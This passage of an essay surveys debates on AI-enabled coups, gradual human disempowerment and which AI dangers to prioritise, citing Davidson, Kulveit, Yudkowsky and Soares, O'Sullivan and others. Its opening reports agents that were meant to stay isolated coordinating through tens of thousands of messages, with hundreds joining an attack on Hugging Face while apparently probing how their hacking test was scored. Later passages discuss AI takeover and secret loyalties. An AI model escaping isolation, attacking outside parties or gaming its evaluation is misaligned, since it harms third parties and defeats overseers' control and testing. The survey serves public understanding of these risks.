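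Critics of the coup argument doubt that the AI would stay loyal. Some readers objected online that a plotter who relied on AI to seize power would make it easy for the AI to take power itself, since he would have removed the people who might have stopped it. An incident in July 2026 gives this some weight. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored. A plotter could not safely trust an army that behaved like this. But the incident also shows that hundreds of agents can work together without people organising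 them, which is part of what a plotter would need.

Competition is another obstacle. Exclusive access requires one group to be well ahead, and several companies in the United States and China now make models of broadly similar ability. Armed forces also adopt new equipment slowly and usually test it for years. Neither obstacle is permanent. A government could take over the leading company, or buy all its military AI from one supplier because that was cheaper. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy from several independent suppliers, that companies share their most capable systems with several outside bodies, and that auditors look for secret loyalties. In Suarez's terms, the first two measures would keep the unity premise false even if AI made the independence premise true.

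### Losing influence without a seizure of power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose their influence without a coup or a sudden leap in AI. Their premise is that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because these systems need people's work, attention and support. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, their 2025 version for a machine-learning conference, attributes the danger to machines that outcompete people in almost every role, including as workers, decision-makers, artists and companions.

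In the economy, a company that replaces its staff with cheaper and better AI will beat one that doesn't, so wages shrink and managers leave more decisions to software. In culture, ideas have always depended on people to spread them, so a movement that ruined its followers tended to die out. AI could write and spread ideas whether or not they were good for anyone. The state has to keep its citizens reasonably healthy, educated and content because it depends on them for taxes, soldiers and officials.

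More general AI could make a government less dependent on taxes from ordinary people. Suppose a government has an income of 100, of which 80 comes from taxes on what people earn and spend. If everyone refused to pay, it would lose 80% of its income and probably fall. Now suppose AI does most of the work, the government's income rises to 250, and only 25 of it comes from ordinary people. If they all refused to pay, the government would still have 225, more than twice its original income. People would still have the right to protest, but their refusal to pay would cost the government 25 instead of 80.

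Kulveit and colleagues argue that these changes would reinforce one another. Companies that no longer need workers could lobby for laws that suit AI, and people in a culture full of AI-written material might approve of handing over more decisions to AI. Each step could look sensible to the person taking it.

This is closer to the unplanned drift that Stray described than to Suarez's talk. Kaczynski also predicted the loss of bargaining power, but narrow bots can't cause it. A credit scorecard may decide who gets a mortgage, but the lender still needs borrowers with wages to repay it. Kulveit and colleagues most fear that all humans will lose influence, including the few at the top, so their argument supports Suarez's conclusion only if the process stops before it reaches those few.

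Davidson thinks it probably would stop there. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, he points out that income from AI would go to the people who owned it. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them and give people the money. People with money would still decide which films and articles were worth making. He also doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would compete so fiercely that they all lost control, particularly if they had truthful AI to warn them. He guesses that this outcome is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power among people or a catastrophe caused by AI that pursues the wrong goals.

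He also tried to make the strongest opposing case he could. He imagined a world with about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries, where competition rewards AI that sometimes pursues its own preferences. People who profited from such AI would come to believe this was fine and stop wanting software that contradicted them. The minority who insisted on truthful AI would slowly fall behind. He found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, though it still depends on AI that doesn't fully serve its owners.

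Kulveit has replied that someone can hold formal power without real power. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how the government spends them. He also argues that what people want to buy depends on their culture, so control over what AI produces could change the demand that Davidson relies on. The comparison with kings supports him less than it looks, because English kings noticed they were losing power, and shareholders and presidents might too. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him, and James II fled after an invasion.

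If Davidson is right, he has weakened Kulveit's argument and strengthened Suarez's. In his version, a few owners and officials keep their power while everyone else loses theirs, whether or not they planned it. This doesn't establish the unity premise, since the owners might remain rivals. But if they no longer needed anyone else's work, they could shut out the rest of the population without agreeing on anything.

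Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects on sociological grounds that scenarios of gradual decline include only feedback that makes things worse. In the scenarios he examines, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, but historically people have organised, resisted and changed how they used new technology. People also act on what they expect. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Jedlička therefore thinks the worst disruption could come before very advanced AI exists, as people fight over what they think is coming. He calls such a disruption a "social singularity".

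Robodebt and RealPage support Jedlička's objection that people will resist, because lawyers, tenants and voters pushed back and changed what happened. But they succeeded against a government that needed votes and a company that needed customers. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments and companies to need people less, so showing that people will resist doesn't show that their resistance will still work. Much of this disagreement depends on timing. If opposition begins while most people still have jobs, they can use strikes and taxes as well as votes, and Jedlička gives good reasons to expect it to begin early.

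### Which danger should come first

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think it is a mistake to worry about who will control advanced AI, because nobody will. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers train an AI until it behaves well rather than designing its goals, so it can end up with goals that nobody chose. They think a superintelligence with such goals would have no use for people and could defeat any attempt to stop it, so a dictator who built one would die along with everyone else. They want an international agreement to stop anyone from building one.

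In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, the humanities scholar James O'Sullivan argues that this kind of warning serves the companies that build AI. By describing their product as a possible threat to humanity, executives present themselves as its indispensable guardians and draw attention away from warehouse workers whose scanners time every movement. He points out that today's surveillance systems need only "pattern matching at scale". His account of Sam Altman's dismissal by OpenAI's board in November 2023 is also about a few people keeping control. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within days.

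O'Sullivan is right that narrow systems already do harm, as the earlier evidence on benefits and policing shows, but some of his examples are weak. He lists social credit systems that score citizens' trustworthiness, although researchers have found no national score for individuals in China. He also complains that an American executive order put its strictest duties on the developers of very large models, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Other critics still described existing models as narrow in late 2025, which is hard to reconcile with agents that can do two days' programming.

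*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, tests O'Sullivan's central claim that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from present harms. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Throughout, participants were more concerned about the immediate harms. This is good evidence about the public's attention, but O'Sullivan's complaint is largely about how governments divide their budgets and what researchers choose to study, which the experiments don't show.

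The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to adopt them. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to rearrange buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through important institutions at a similar pace, which would give courts, regulators and employers time to adapt. They also reject the idea that intelligence lies on a single scale with superintelligence at the top. They focus instead on a program's power, which people can limit by restricting what it can access.

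The cautious banks in the Bank of England's survey fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow change well, but a government in a hurry may be less careful. DOGE, for example, had access to Treasury systems within weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that slow change is harmless. They worry more about inequality, concentrated power and mass surveillance than about superintelligence, so their fears are close to O'Sullivan's.

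These positions contradict one another less than the tone of the dispute suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether people could keep a far more capable AI under control, and they can't both be right. But a person could accept everything O'Sullivan reports about warehouses and surveillance and still think that superintelligence would kill everyone. O'Sullivan even suggests that developers should have to prove their systems safe before releasing them, and that countries could agree to limit the most dangerous research. MacAskill and Moorhouse explicitly reject the view that everything depends on whether AI does what its developers intend. They list new weapons, takeover by AI, takeover by the people who control superintelligence, and several other problems.

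Davidson's notes suggest leaving most work on gradual disempowerment until people can see it happening and have better AI to help. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against waiting on the wider set of problems, because some will arrive before any trustworthy superintelligence does, and because groups will agree to share power more readily before they know who will have it. If AI compressed a century of technical progress into ten years, as they think likely, elections and court cases would still take as long as they do now. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as a reason to doubt the forecast, since slow institutions would also slow the spread of AI.

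These writers disagree most sharply over remedies. Most could support some form of outside inspection of the leading AI companies, because it would help against secret loyalties, hidden accumulation of power and badly trained AI. Sharing the most capable systems among several bodies would make a coup harder, but Yudkowsky and Soares think it would also mean more groups that might build something fatal. Their proposed treaty would require governments to find and monitor large collections of advanced computer chips. Narayanan and Kapoor object that attempts to keep AI in a few hands concentrate power and create single points of failure. A treaty could reduce that danger by letting rival states inspect one another's sites. Without such checks, it could prevent superintelligence and still leave a few governments in control of the most powerful computers.
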